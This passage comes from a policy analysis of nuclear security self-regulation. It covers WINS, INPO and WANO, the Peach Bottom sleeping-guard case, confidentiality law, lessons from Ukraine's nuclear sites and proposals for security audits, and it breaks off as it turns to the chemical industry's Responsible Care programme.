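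The NRC proposed fining Exelon $65,000, which the company said it would pay, according to Fox News' *Sleeping guards lead to 65g fine for nuclear plant operator*. Lochbaum was therefore wrong to write that the NRC did not fine Exelon. In POGO's *With Small Fine, NRC Doesn't Rise To Hold EXELON Accountable*, an investigator doubted that the fine would even cover the cost of the NRC's inquiry. The fine was about a twentieth, before adjusting for inflation, of the one the NRC had proposed after the operators slept in 1987.

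The NRC Office of the Inspector General's report on the case criticised the decision to refer the letter to Exelon. Two of the letter's three allegations concerned Exelon's own managers, and NRC policy was not to refer such allegations to the company. The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) was less critical and expressed doubt that further questions would have changed the outcome. Guards from the team continued to deny knowing of sleeping colleagues even after the broadcast, which supports that view. But their denials are also a reason to think that interviews were the wrong method, and the letter had proposed a better one.

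Security at Peach Bottom seems to have had no peer oversight. INPO left security to others, WINS did not yet exist, and neither NRC report mentions a review by any industry body. Exelon brought in outside experts only after the video emerged. Until then, the NRC had relied on Exelon, which relied largely on what the guards and their managers said.

Visiting reviewers might still have missed the sleeping guards, as INPO's evaluators seem to have missed the sleeping operators. An industry body could have helped more by giving guards a way to report problems other than to their employer, to Exelon or to the NRC.

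### What companies pledged in 2016

World leaders held four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, and companies held Nuclear Industry Summits alongside them. NEI organised the last industry summit, in Washington in March 2016. Three working groups prepared recommendations beforehand on the industry's role in security, on cyberattacks, and on the use, storage and transport of nuclear and radioactive material.

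WINS and the Stanley Foundation, an American policy organisation, held a meeting in Vienna in September 2015 to discuss the leaders' summits. Some of the audience felt that companies had been seen as a nuisance to the summits, according to the Stanley Foundation's *Sustainable Nuclear Security Governance*. Everyone who voted agreed that the industry had an "essential responsibility" to secure nuclear material, but this was easy to agree on because the question did not cover how much companies should do or pay.

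The companies' joint statement of 2016 was more specific. They pledged, among other things, to:

- protect all the nuclear and radioactive material that industry uses
- keep stocks of the most sensitive material as small as technology and cost allowed
- encourage managers and staff to take safety and security seriously
- strengthen their defences against cyberattacks
- tell the public how well security works, as far as the rules allowed.

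These are sensible aims, but a company could keep all its material and still claim to have honoured the second pledge if it decided that reducing its stocks would cost too much.

Even so, the statement went too far for some companies and in the wrong direction for others. The World Nuclear Association, a London trade body whose members range from uranium miners to reactor operators, found that companies disagreed about the pledges and the scope of their responsibilities. In *Advancing Good Practice*, Greg Kaser, who worked for the association, and Roger Howsley, the first head of WINS, add that the drafting was not fully inclusive and that some governments stayed out of the leaders' summits.

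National differences probably explain part of the disagreement. In many countries the police or gendarmerie guard nuclear sites, while elsewhere operators employ guards or hire a security company. A promise to secure all material therefore means much more work for some companies than for others.

Kaser and Howsley point out that a nuclear plant in a competitive market cannot simply charge more for its electricity to pay for guards. They argue that fear of terrorism has led governments to prioritise unlikely armed assaults over likelier threats. They think companies are best placed to protect their own computer networks, while the state should deal with threats beyond an operator's capacity. This division is reasonable, but it also suits companies that would like the state to bear the most expensive risks.

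The association reorganised its security working group in 2018 to give companies a place to settle such questions. The group's new terms of reference, agreed in 2019, make the state entirely responsible for the national security regime and licence holders responsible for implementing physical protection. The group shares good practice, as WINS does, but it also establishes "the view of the industry" on security. The association can put that view to governments as an observer on the IAEA committee on nuclear security guidance.

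The group's first two-year programme covered insider threats, cybersecurity, corporate governance and gender diversity, among other subjects. The group has written briefings that companies can use to train staff, and the association encourages members to report publicly on their security. The group's terms of reference do not include checking whether companies have kept their 2016 pledges.

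## What can security staff share when the details are secret?

Security staff can share how they manage security with almost anyone, but the details of a site's defences with very few people. WINS therefore concentrates on management and holds no secrets about its members. This means it cannot count incidents or check whether anyone has learned from them. Sharing has still worked in some cases, notably in WINS's interviews with Ukrainian nuclear workers and in a small forum for cybersecurity specialists.

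### Why useful lessons are dangerous

When a valve sticks and shuts down a reactor, the operator can warn every other plant about that type of valve without making another failure more likely. But if a plant reports that an employee carried uranium past a faulty detector, the report helps other plants check their own detectors and also shows any thief who hears it what to try. The danger lasts until every site with the same weakness has fixed it, and the worst-run sites will probably be the last to do so.

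The law also limits what people can say. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act protects "safeguards information", which includes detailed security plans. Anyone who discloses it without permission risks a fine or prosecution. In Britain, disclosing information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site can lead to seven years in prison. A manager who is unsure whether the law covers a particular lesson has good reason not to share it, because there is no penalty for keeping quiet.

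Managers may also be tempted to call a problem sensitive when it is mainly embarrassing, because the same rule that hides a broken alarm from thieves hides it from journalists and neighbours.

### WINS's code of conduct

WINS's first answer is the one Howsley proposed before it opened, which is to discuss management and leave out the specifics of any site. Its code of conduct covers members who want to go further. Under the code, as WINS sets it out, a member who shares sensitive information should say:

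- which parts need protection
- how long the protection should last
- who may have access, and on what conditions
- how to handle the material.

Members who receive the information must treat it as private and should use it only for its intended purpose. They need the consent of the person who shared it before they pass it on. Members exchange such information with one another, not with WINS, which says it "never acquires, stores or shares" sensitive information about them.

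These rules are sensible for honest people. A member who breaks them may lose their membership, but membership is free, and losing it would mean little to someone willing to help a thief. WINS cannot investigate all its members as a government would before granting a security clearance. The code also lets members set the terms for sharing information that often belongs to an employer or a state, which may not have agreed to share it. In practice, members protect their sites mainly by choosing what not to share.

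### One theft at three levels of detail

Suppose a technician at a fuel factory steals small amounts of enriched uranium for six months before a stock check reveals the loss. Insiders carried out almost all known thefts of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The factory's security manager could describe the technician's theft in three ways.

| Level | What the manager says | What other sites learn | Who could safely hear it |
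|---|---|---|---|
| Management lesson | A supervisor knew that the technician was in debt, and a colleague had seen him working alone at night, but nobody connected the two. | Make one person responsible for collecting concerns about staff. | Anyone |
| Procedure | Two people had to be present whenever the store was open, but the second often signed the log afterwards. The door now needs both their badges. | Check whether two people are really there, and make the rule hard to evade. | The regulator, and security managers whom the factory has reason to trust |
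| Site detail | The manager names the store and the broken detector, and says how much uranium could disappear before the accounts showed it. | How to repair this factory's defences. | The police, the regulator and cleared staff who need to know |

The management lesson is safe to publish but easy to ignore, since most managers will believe their own staff would have connected the two reports. The procedure is more useful because managers could compare the log with camera recordings the next morning and find out whether their staff sign late.

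WINS could put the management lesson in a guide. It could also let members discuss the procedure in general terms at a workshop, if the factory and its government agreed. It would not share the site detail. Leaving out the factory's name would help, but not much if the country had only one fuel factory.

That limit is reasonable, but other sites sometimes need a site's details. If the detector broke because of a design fault, every site with the same model needs to know quickly. WINS's policy would prevent it from collecting the details and sending out a warning. The factory would have to rely on the manufacturer to warn the others, or on its government, which might not know who uses the model abroad.

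### What WINS cannot know without records

WINS holds no incident records, so it cannot say whether insider thefts are becoming more common or whether the two-person rule fails more often at night. It also cannot return to a site a year later to check that a door meant to require two badges actually does.

Reactor operators can do much better with safety than with security, because they report their safety mishaps to INPO and WANO. WANO could identify its "silent" units only because it knew what the others had reported. Without any records, no one can distinguish a site that has had no incidents from one that has concealed them.

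Counting security incidents requires little secret information. An operator could state whether an insider was involved, what type of control failed, how long the problem lasted and how someone noticed it. The IAEA already keeps a database of thefts and losses that states report. A similar record of operators' near misses, published as multi-year totals, could show which controls fail most often.

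But even a stripped-down database would attract spies, and some operators would trust WINS less if it had one. The database would still be worth building, but with 17 staff and little money to spare, WINS has good reason to leave it to someone else.

### How US courts came to protect INPO's reports

INPO does keep detailed records, including reports on events at reactors. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, sued the NRC for these reports. INPO had given them to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent, and it joined the case on the NRC's side. After an appeal, the trial judge considered the dispute again and ruled for the NRC (Jackson, 1990, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*).

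The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request US government records, but agencies can withhold confidential commercial information. Since 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington had generally asked whether disclosure would make it harder for the government to obtain such information or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

In 1992 the same court kept that test for information that companies had to hand over, but adopted an easier one for information they gave voluntarily. An agency could withhold voluntary information if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met this easier test. The judges reasoned that people would stop confiding in the government if it broke their confidence. The campaigners pointed out that the NRC could order INPO to provide the reports. The court replied that the Act does not oblige an agency to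 use its powers to make as much information public as possible.

The Supreme Court changed the law in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a South Dakota newspaper that wanted to know how much each shop received in food stamps. The court ruled that a supplier of information need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

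The 1992 test has lost most of its importance as a special rule for information given voluntarily, because its central idea now also applies to information that companies must provide. INPO's reports would very probably still qualify. A campaigner could cite a 2016 amendment, under which an agency must usually foresee some harm from disclosure before it withholds a record, but INPO would reply that disclosure would make plants report less candidly.

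That is a serious argument, since INPO depends on plants admitting their mistakes. But confidentiality can also leave the public uninformed. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* found that on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC had not issued its own notice of a potential safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. INPO warned the plants each time, but people living near them may not have known, because INPO's reports are not public.

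Outsiders also struggle to check whether the NRC acts on what INPO finds. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, Public Citizen once compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated. Public Citizen was a fierce critic of the industry, and a plant can fall short of INPO's standards without breaking any NRC rule. Still, the comparison is useful, and the court rulings make it hard to repeat.

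The rulings matter less for security plans, because US law already protects those separately. They also do not protect WINS, which is based in Vienna, from courts outside the United States. This is another reason for WINS not to hold its members' secrets.

### What Ukraine's nuclear workers taught

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the first major war in a country with a large nuclear power industry. On the first day, Russian forces seized Chornobyl, where the last reactor had closed in 2000. The following week they took Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. WINS began collecting accounts from people who worked in the industry.

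WINS published the first volume of *Voices of Ukraine* in May 2023. The book has 17 stories, according to ISP NPP, a Ukrainian nuclear safety institute whose employees Serhii Paskevych and Olena Pareniuk both contributed. Paskevych recalled the invasion of Chornobyl and how he then fought in the territorial defence of Chernihiv. Pareniuk fled west with her son after the first attack on Zaporizhzhia. A site's security plan may assume that its experts will be available in a crisis, but some of them may have to join the army or get their families to safety.

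WINS (2025) reports that the second volume has 22 testimonies, some from people who survived captivity and torture. It covers the occupation of both sites and how senior officials made decisions at critical moments. WINS offers the volume as a download, so its lessons can reach far more people than a workshop could.

The war in Ukraine challenged some basic assumptions of nuclear security. States plan for thieves and terrorists, and NTI's *Protecting Nuclear Facilities During War* points out that nobody designed nuclear sites to hold off a national army. An operator can't solve that problem with better guards. But staff at sites in peaceful countries can still learn from the experience of Ukrainian staff.

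One lesson security staff can share is that defenders may have to hold back. In *Moving Forward in a New Nuclear Security Paradigm*, his July 2022 speech as WINS's executive director, Van Dassen said that the defenders of Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia had fought with restraint because they knew what damage to the site could do. He thought this mattered everywhere, not only in war. If he is right, sites should put more effort into stopping attackers before they reach the sensitive buildings, and exercises should penalise guards who would have hit a cooling pipe.

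Another lesson is that a site needs a way to relieve its staff. Kovchegin (2025), in *The Nuclear Dimensions of the War in Ukraine*, reports that 210 workers were trapped at Chornobyl for over a month without a normal change of shift. At Zaporizhzhia the qualified workforce fell from about 11,500 to around 5,000, and Russian forces tortured or kidnapped some employees to make them sign contracts with Russian nuclear organisations. Kovchegin has consulted on US nuclear security programmes in the region for 20 years, so his account is a useful check on the one from WINS. Few sites will ever face an occupation, but an epidemic or a flood could also keep the next shift away.

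People at Chornobyl told van Dassen that some of the Russian specialists who arrived with the occupiers had been their partners in joint projects before the war. He said the staff's openness had later been used against them, and he asked whether it was still acceptable to discuss nuclear security at meetings that Russian officials attended. A code of conduct would not have helped, because the specialists' own government had sent them.

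The interviews probably worked because they dealt mostly with people and decisions, which witnesses can describe without revealing a site's current defences. Secrecy also mattered less at sites that Russian troops had already entered, and the workers wanted the world to know what had happened to them.

That reason also limits the evidence. Ukraine's energy ministry and Energoatom, the state nuclear company, helped launch the second volume in Kyiv, where a minister called eyewitness accounts "a powerful weapon" against Russian propaganda. Interviewees may have found it easier to describe Russian cruelty than mistakes in their own side's preparations, though other operators would need to know about those mistakes too.

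WINS has turned some of its work on the war into practical advice, including a 2023 report in its *Special Report Series* on securing radioactive sources in wartime. It held an exercise on the same subject in Vienna in 2025.

### Do small closed groups share more?

The Cyber Nuclear Forum began in 2019 and meets by invitation only. NTI's *Cyber Nuclear Forum* (2021) describes workshops of several days, held twice a year for no more than 40 people who protect nuclear facilities from cyberattacks. The participants discuss case studies from around the world and set the agenda with a steering committee. Britain's foreign ministry and NTI paid to start the forum. Bruce Power, Exelon and Urenco, which all ran nuclear facilities at the time, supported the first meetings.

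NTI handed the Cyber-Nuclear Forum over to WINS at the forum's ninth meeting, near Toronto in June 2024. Nearly 30 experts from nine countries discussed how to respond to cyberattacks and manage suppliers, according to WINS's *Cyber-Nuclear Forum Moves to the World Institute for Nuclear Security* (2024). More than 30 met in Amsterdam in autumn 2025, where they visited a research reactor and discussed topics including remote access for maintenance.

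People are likely to speak more candidly in a small group because the risk of a leak is lower. If each participant has a 1% chance of leaking something, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 26% with 30 people (1 − 0.99³⁰) and about 95% with 300. People who meet twice a year also have more to lose by betraying a confidence, and they can return a favour.

But who attends may matter more than how many people do. WINS's ordinary workshops are not much larger than the forum. Its *International Best Practices Workshop on the Role of Advanced Technologies* had 47 delegates in February 2026, seven more than the forum's limit. They included regulators and companies that sell digital technology. WINS kept the discussion unclassified, let people vote anonymously and allowed them to report what they heard but not who said it. Even so, an operator may not want to describe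 a failure in front of regulators who can fine it or companies that want to sell it a solution.

The forum promises discussion without vendors, and NTI's 2021 list of selected participants includes no regulators. It does include Fizpribor, a Russian company that makes control systems for reactors, so the rule on vendors can't have been absolute. It also includes the Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology in Ukraine, which shelling heavily damaged in 2022. A small group can be as vulnerable as a large one when its members' governments become enemies, though there is no sign that Fizpribor misused anything it heard.

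The best evidence that participants find the forum useful is that operators have helped pay for it, whereas governments provide most of WINS's money. NTI also quotes participants who took ideas home, but it chose those quotations for a brochure. Nobody seems to have measured whether people disclose more at the forum than at a workshop. WINS runs both, so it could anonymously ask participants at each whether they had described a failure at their own site and whether they had heard anything they would act on.

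Small groups also leave out most of the people who need help. A site with no cybersecurity specialist is unlikely to be invited, even though the forum asks richer members to help pay for experts from countries new to nuclear power. WINS's annual report for 2025 lists what participants discussed in Amsterdam but not what they concluded. A sensible compromise would be for the forum to discuss procedures in private and then agree on a version that WINS could send to all its members.

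## Why has WINS not become an INPO for security?

US utilities let INPO judge them because they feared another accident, earned more when their reactors ran reliably, and answered to an insurer and a regulator that took INPO seriously. WINS has had none of these advantages. National borders and state secrecy also hold it back, but less than they seem to. WANO reviews reactors worldwide, and even the United States, where one regulator oversees all nuclear power stations, has no INPO for security. WINS tried to develop security reviews with WANO's help, and two analysts proposed audits that insurers and lenders would reward. Neither idea has given an industry body regular access to operators' security arrangements.

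### The two bodies side by side

| | INPO | WINS |
|---|---|---|
| Founding event | Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979 | None |
| Founders | US utilities | A charity, a professional society and the US government |
| Members | Companies that run reactors | 10,406 individuals and, under a new programme, companies |
| Dues | About $112 million in 2024 | None for individuals; price for companies on request |
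| Right of entry | Evaluates every US nuclear power station regularly | Only when the host asks and pays |
| Grades | 1 to 5, given privately to the chief executive | None, but sites can score themselves |
| After a bad result | Extra visits, pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance | The host decides what to do |
| Backing from a regulator | The NRC relies on INPO to check training | No regulator appears to require its reviews or certificates |
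| Staff | 300, and about 60 on loan | 17 at the end of 2025 |
| Reach | All US nuclear power stations, and some abroad through WANO | People in 169 countries, at sites from power stations to hospitals |

INPO spent $113 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*, which summarises its tax filings. That is over 25 times what WINS spent in 2025. INPO paid its president $7.6 million in 2024, up from $2.5 million the year before, and his 2024 pay alone exceeded WINS's total spending in 2025. The filing lists $112 million in "contributions", which must be mostly members' dues. That is more than $1 million for each reactor in the United States, though some of the money may come from suppliers and companies abroad.

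More money would not give WINS the right to enter a site. CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), the summary of a talk by INPO's former head, James Ellis, describes how the industry's leaders "ceded significant authorities" to INPO. But they kept control of it. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member utilities, whom the members elected every year. Those companies could have weakened INPO whenever they disliked its criticism, but they tolerated it because each wanted INPO to keep criticising the others.

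No operator has given WINS comparable authority, and a security manager who joins cannot commit an employer to anything.

The regulator's support also makes INPO hard to ignore. The NRC and INPO meet every year about training accreditation, under an agreement they last renewed in December 2022. The NRC scheduled the latest meeting for August 2026. An operator that ignores WINS does not have to explain why to its regulator.

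### Would an attack have changed things?

The nuclear industry created INPO after Three Mile Island and WANO after Chernobyl, and WANO began rating plants after Fukushima. Decker and Rauhut asked why the industry waits for a disaster when it already knows that better practices reduce risk. In about 2017, Howsley, who then ran WINS, told Nuclear Engineering International that only the very best companies were paying enough attention to integrating security with the rest of their management. He thought it would take "years or a major incident" for the others to integrate it fully.

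The attacks of September 2001 were a major incident, although not at a nuclear site. The NRC responded by revising the design basis threat, and Congress later required regular mock attacks. US companies did not set up their own security inspectorate. After Russian troops captured Zaporizhzhia in 2022, operators elsewhere did not set one up either.

Nobody expects a power company to stop an army or a hijacked airliner, so people looked to governments after both events. Three Mile Island was different because the company's own equipment and staff had failed. The closest equivalent in security would be an employee stealing enough uranium for a bomb from a badly run site. That might frighten other companies into inspecting one another, but a government could just as easily respond by putting its own guards on every site.

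The absence of a disaster is therefore a good explanation for why companies have felt little urgency. It is less certain that a disaster would have produced an INPO for security.

### Borders, secrets and different kinds of site

States regard nuclear security as a national matter and may not want to share the information a reviewer needs. For example, 20 guards may be enough to protect a site against three thieves but not against a dozen attackers with explosives, so a reviewer has to know which attackers the state expects the site to withstand.

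Secrecy makes a worldwide inspectorate very difficult, but it should not prevent a national one. US companies already use a common template for their secret security plans, and guards from several companies served together on the industry's mock attack team. A US body could recruit reviewers already allowed to see such information.

Governments also accept foreign inspectors when they have a strong enough reason. Under safeguards agreements, the IAEA checks that states have not diverted nuclear material. If it finds suspicious practices, it can refer a state to its Board of Governors, and sanctions may follow. Safeguards visits are less sensitive than a security review because inspectors do not need to know how quickly armed guards would arrive, but the inspectors still enter places that governments guard closely.

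Borders have not stopped WANO from reviewing safety either. Its confidential ratings compare each plant with the rest of the world's nuclear industry, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). INPO works through WANO's Atlanta centre with plants in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. Jeff Place, the INPO executive, told Gallier that its work at Koeberg in South Africa was exactly the same as at Byron in Illinois.

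WANO's job is also easier because it mainly deals with power reactors. A control room supervisor from Canada will recognise most of what happens in a Korean control room. Some WINS members guard plutonium, while others look after a single radioactive source in a hospital, and one grade could not sensibly compare their sites. Differences between sites are therefore a better explanation for WINS not becoming an INPO than differences between countries. Even so, WINS could grade one kind of site at a time, and its maturity scale for irradiation plants is already a step towards that.

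### Can anyone grade security?

A good security grade would go out of date sooner than a good safety grade. A pump that has run well for ten years will probably run well next year if staff maintain it, but a fence that has kept out thieves for that long may not keep out the next ones, who can study it and bring a drone.

That is a reason to review sites more often and test them with mock attacks, but not to avoid grades altogether, because many weaknesses help almost any attacker. The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom would have helped a thief, a terrorist or a protester. INPO's grades also depend heavily on how managers behave, and managers who ignore complaints this year will probably ignore them next year.

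Serious thefts and attacks are also too rare to be a useful measure of whether a security body works. Suppose there are 400 sites and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious theft or attack in any year. There would be one about every 25 years. If a security body halved the risk, there would be one about every 50 years, and it would take centuries to confirm that the body had made a difference.

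But reactor meltdowns are rare too, so INPO tracks smaller events that could lead to worse ones. It calls these "consequential events" and aims to halve their number over the ten years from 2020. Place said the industry had beaten the target every year. All the plants INPO deals with, including those abroad, now report the same data.

A security body could do the same with failed alarms, missed radio checks and doors left unlocked, if operators agreed to report them. If each of the 400 sites had two such lapses a year, the body would have 800 to study, and a fall to 400 would be obvious within a year. Managers might cause that fall just by reporting fewer lapses, so inspectors would have to check the records.

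According to Howsley, one of the nuclear sector's top problems is that it lacks measures of whether security spending works. Without them, it is hard for a security manager to prove that a review was worth the money. But the lack of measures is also partly a result of having no INPO for security, since INPO and its members had to build their own measures over decades.

### What would companies gain?

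Better security seldom pays for itself, unlike the reliability improvements that INPO recommends. Howsley said that security had to stop being "a constant drain on resources" and that operators typically spent more than 80% of their security budgets on guards.

He also saw ways to save money, such as replacing some guards with cameras and automatic sensors. Operators would welcome a reviewer who could show them how to do this safely, but they can buy such advice from a consultant without letting their competitors grade the result.

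Cybersecurity is an exception, because a cyberattack on a control system could stop a plant from producing electricity. Operators have also been most willing to pay for cooperation in this field. They supported the Cyber Nuclear Forum's first meetings but not the founding of WINS. This is only one case, but it suggests that companies' interest in security depends heavily on whether it affects their output.

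An operator whose guards are police or work for a contractor has less control over security than over its reactors. Other chief executives can embarrass the head of a utility, but not a police force that answers to none of them. This is a serious obstacle in some countries, but in others it is mainly a matter of contracts, since a company can dismiss a contractor that performs badly, as Exelon did after the Peach Bottom video. Police also take part in voluntary work on security. According to WINS, law enforcement staff made up 7% of participants at its events in 2025.

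The United States is a useful test of these explanations. It has one regulator, similar power stations and companies that already cooperate on security, yet INPO leaves security to others. The lack of a profit and the lack of a disaster that companies could blame on one of their own can explain this, but borders, police forces and the variety of sites cannot.

The NRC's mock attacks may also have made another inspectorate seem unnecessary, although companies wanted INPO even while the NRC was inspecting their safety closely. Once operators run their own exercises, companies will have a better reason to check one another. If they still don't, it will most likely be because they see too little benefit.

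### What became of the work with WANO?

WANO had member companies, trained reviewers and access to plants, all of which WINS lacked. According to NTI, the two bodies announced a joint working group, to start in 2012, on how safety and security affect each other. A locked door, for instance, may keep out an intruder but delay staff in a fire. The group was to identify the best ways to manage such conflicts. Curtis, who then chaired WINS, wanted emergency plans to work whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

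WINS now offers a best practice guide on this subject, with a questionnaire for managers. The guide may have come out of the joint group, which otherwise seems to have left little public record of its work.

WINS was more ambitious about peer reviews. Howsley asked publicly why WANO continued to oversee companies' management of safety but not of security. He wanted the same level of review for both, and argued that nobody could call a plant safe without knowing whether its security worked. He was right, because a saboteur can cause the accidents that safety staff work to prevent.

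In WINS's *Annual Report* (2017), he looked forward to working with WANO on peer review that year. At the tenth anniversary in 2018, Nunn told members that WINS was developing a peer review programme for nuclear security "with WANO's help".

The work may have led to WINS's *Peer Review of Corporate Security Assurance*, a paper on how to plan, carry out and report a review of whether a site's security systems are ready for use. The method is suitable for sites including power stations, fuel plants and research reactors. NTI (2021) listed the paper among the resources that could help countries act on the recommendations of its security index. WINS's description of the paper does not mention WANO.

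No programme appeared that operators had to join. WINS still sells its reviews one at a time, and WANO's *Peer Review* results still concern nuclear safety and plant reliability. In 2025 WINS signed agreements with eight more organisations, including Energoatom and the World Nuclear Association, but not with WANO, which the annual report does not mention.

Neither body seems to have explained publicly why the programme went no further. WANO may have feared for its existing work, which depends on governments letting foreign reviewers into their power stations. Some governments might have become more reluctant if those reviewers had also begun asking about guards. WENRA's *Interfaces between nuclear safety and nuclear security*, a report by western European regulators, describes the same tension between openness in safety and confidentiality in security.

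WANO could avoid most sensitive details by adding security only to its reviews of head offices. Reviewers could ask which director is responsible for security, how often the board discusses it and what happened to the last serious complaint. After studying how operators and regulators reported on security governance in the 53 states that attended the 2014 summit, WINS argues that operators can give even the public meaningful assurances about it without putting sensitive information at risk. A confidential review should be easier for governments to accept than public reporting.

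### Reviews at a state's invitation

The IAEA already sends international experts to review a state's nuclear security if the state invites them, mainly through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service. The experts can examine how the state oversees security and how individual sites carry it out. They then make recommendations and may return to see what has changed, but they cannot order the state to do anything.

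| | INPO evaluation | IAEA security mission | WINS peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to it | The company, by belonging to INPO | The state | The operator |
| What happens if the host ignores the advice | INPO can go to the company's board | The IAEA can raise it again if the state invites a follow-up | WINS has no further role |

Because the state invites the IAEA mission, the government itself decides what the visitors may see, which WINS cannot do. The IAEA can also advise on faults in a country's laws or in the way its regulator works, which no operator can fix. But states that neglect security may never invite a mission, just as badly run companies are unlikely to buy a review from WINS.

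The IAEA is not close to becoming a stronger inspector. Decker and Rauhut explain that it has no clear mandate to issue binding rules on security, and that states have long resisted giving up control. Even its voluntary guidance can take up to eight years to write, because states have to agree on it. An amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, in force since 2016, requires states to protect their sites, but it sets out general principles and creates no inspections.

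### Audits that pay

Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut, a lawyer who had previously advised WINS, thought that money might persuade companies to accept what governments would not impose. The Stimson Center's *Leveraging the Private Sector to Increase Security at Civilian Nuclear Power Facilities* describes more than 150 confidential interviews for their research and quotes Rauhut calling market incentives "a virtually untapped asset".

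Under a 2016 proposal, WINS would bring operators, insurers, lenders and regulators together to agree on a minimum standard for some part of security, with help from a World Nuclear Association working group. Companies could choose whether to adopt the standard, but independent auditors would check those that did. The auditors would give regulators the most detail and the public only general information.

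Companies that passed would receive a reward, perhaps lower insurance premiums or better loan terms. Meeting the standard could also help a company show a court that it had not been negligent. Decker and Rauhut suggested trying this in one region first, with standards for cybersecurity, export controls and a culture that takes both safety and security seriously. They asked the leaders at the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit to support the effort. Nuclear insurers had already shown interest in taking part.

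A similar system works for reactor components. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers certifies manufacturers that meet its quality standards, and an authorised inspection agency then checks that they continue to comply. Well over 100 companies take part because customers demand it, some after spending heavily on quality control. China reportedly requires the society's mark on any component it imports for its reactors.

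Electricity customers make no such demand of power stations. Few know which station supplied their electricity or how well it is guarded. Decker and Rauhut concluded that ratings matter most in markets with many suppliers, such as transport and contracting. Their proposal is therefore more promising for a company that ships radioactive sources than for one that runs a reactor.

Insurers could take the customers' place, but the reward might be too small. The US company whose guards did badly in a mock attack spent $37 million on that one site. If its insurer had cut its premium by $1 million a year, the company would have needed 37 years to recover the money. A discount would be more persuasive for cheap improvements, such as checking that two people are present when a store is open. Insurers also have few security claims on which to base a discount.

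An earlier standard shows how little demand there was. In 2014 an international standards body published requirements for protecting the computers that monitor and control nuclear power stations. Two years later there was still no procedure for checking whether a station complied, because nobody had asked for one.

Audits can also fail. Decker and Rauhut acknowledged that fraud was common in many industries and that some factories supplying retailers had bribed or deceived their auditors. An auditor may be reluctant to fail an operator that pays it. Governments would also have to let the auditor see protected information, so voluntary standards would not entirely avoid the problem of state secrecy.

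Nobody seems to have put the full proposal into practice. It appeared in February 2016. The summit that was supposed to endorse it, the last of the series, took place within two months. Twelve governments at that summit backed WINS's certificates for individuals, which cost companies much less than an audit would.

WINS and the World Nuclear Association became formal partners in December 2025, almost ten years after Decker and Rauhut proposed that they work together. World Nuclear Association's *New strategic partnership to enhance global nuclear security and operational resilience* gives their aims as strengthening security culture, addressing emerging threats and promoting professional development, none of which requires audits.

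The corporate membership that WINS now offers could bring insurers and operators together, but its benefits do not include cheaper insurance for well-protected sites.

### Would anyone have joined a stronger WINS?

WINS's founders never sought the powers of an inspectorate, so it would be unfair to judge WINS only by its lack of them. Nunn stressed in 2018 that WINS complements governments' regulation and the IAEA's guidance.

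WINS's founders also had good reason not to seek inspection powers. In 2008, a body that demanded the right to inspect would have needed the consent of operators and probably of every government concerned. The operators with the most to hide would have been the most likely to refuse. Today a security manager at a badly run site can join WINS without asking the chief executive to accept an inspection, and may learn something useful. WINS grew from about 800 members when it announced its joint work with WANO to more than 10,000 in 2025. It would very probably have grown more slowly if members had been required to accept inspections.

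But WINS has never made reviews a condition of joining, so the size of its membership does not show that companies would reject them. A demanding body can still attract new members when membership is valuable. For example, TerraPower joined INPO in July 2026, the first advanced reactor company to do so, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

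WINS could also keep free membership for individuals and ask more of companies. If 100 sites agreed to a review every four years, WINS would need to organise 25 a year. If each review took eight people two weeks, they would require 400 weeks of work a year, or four weeks from one expert at each site. WINS's 17 staff could not do this alone, but with reviewers on loan, as at INPO, they would mainly have to train the teams and keep their standards consistent.

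WINS could make these exchanges a condition of corporate membership, starting with a few companies that run similar sites under the same regulator. Fewer companies would join, and WINS might lose fees it needs. In return, a regulator who saw the WINS logo on a company's website would know that experienced outsiders had examined the company's security.

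## How have similar bodies in other industries fared?

Industry bodies have had the most power where a company that ignores them can lose something it needs. Chemical companies could join Responsible Care, their industry's safety programme, and do little. In the programme's first years, members cut pollution no faster than other companies. By contrast, a shop that ignores the security rules for payment cards can lose the right to accept cards. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, an official commission urged offshore oil companies to copy INPO, but the companies created a weaker body inside their lobbying association.

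### A code for chemical companies

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt.

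Few trade associations impose strict codes on their members, because companies can get much of the benefit of an association's lobbying without joining, and strict rules give members a reason to leave. Jennifer Nash compared such codes and found them only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

Responsible Care's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that it could do so by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but never had. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits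 how far companies can jointly punish a competitor.

### Did members pollute less?

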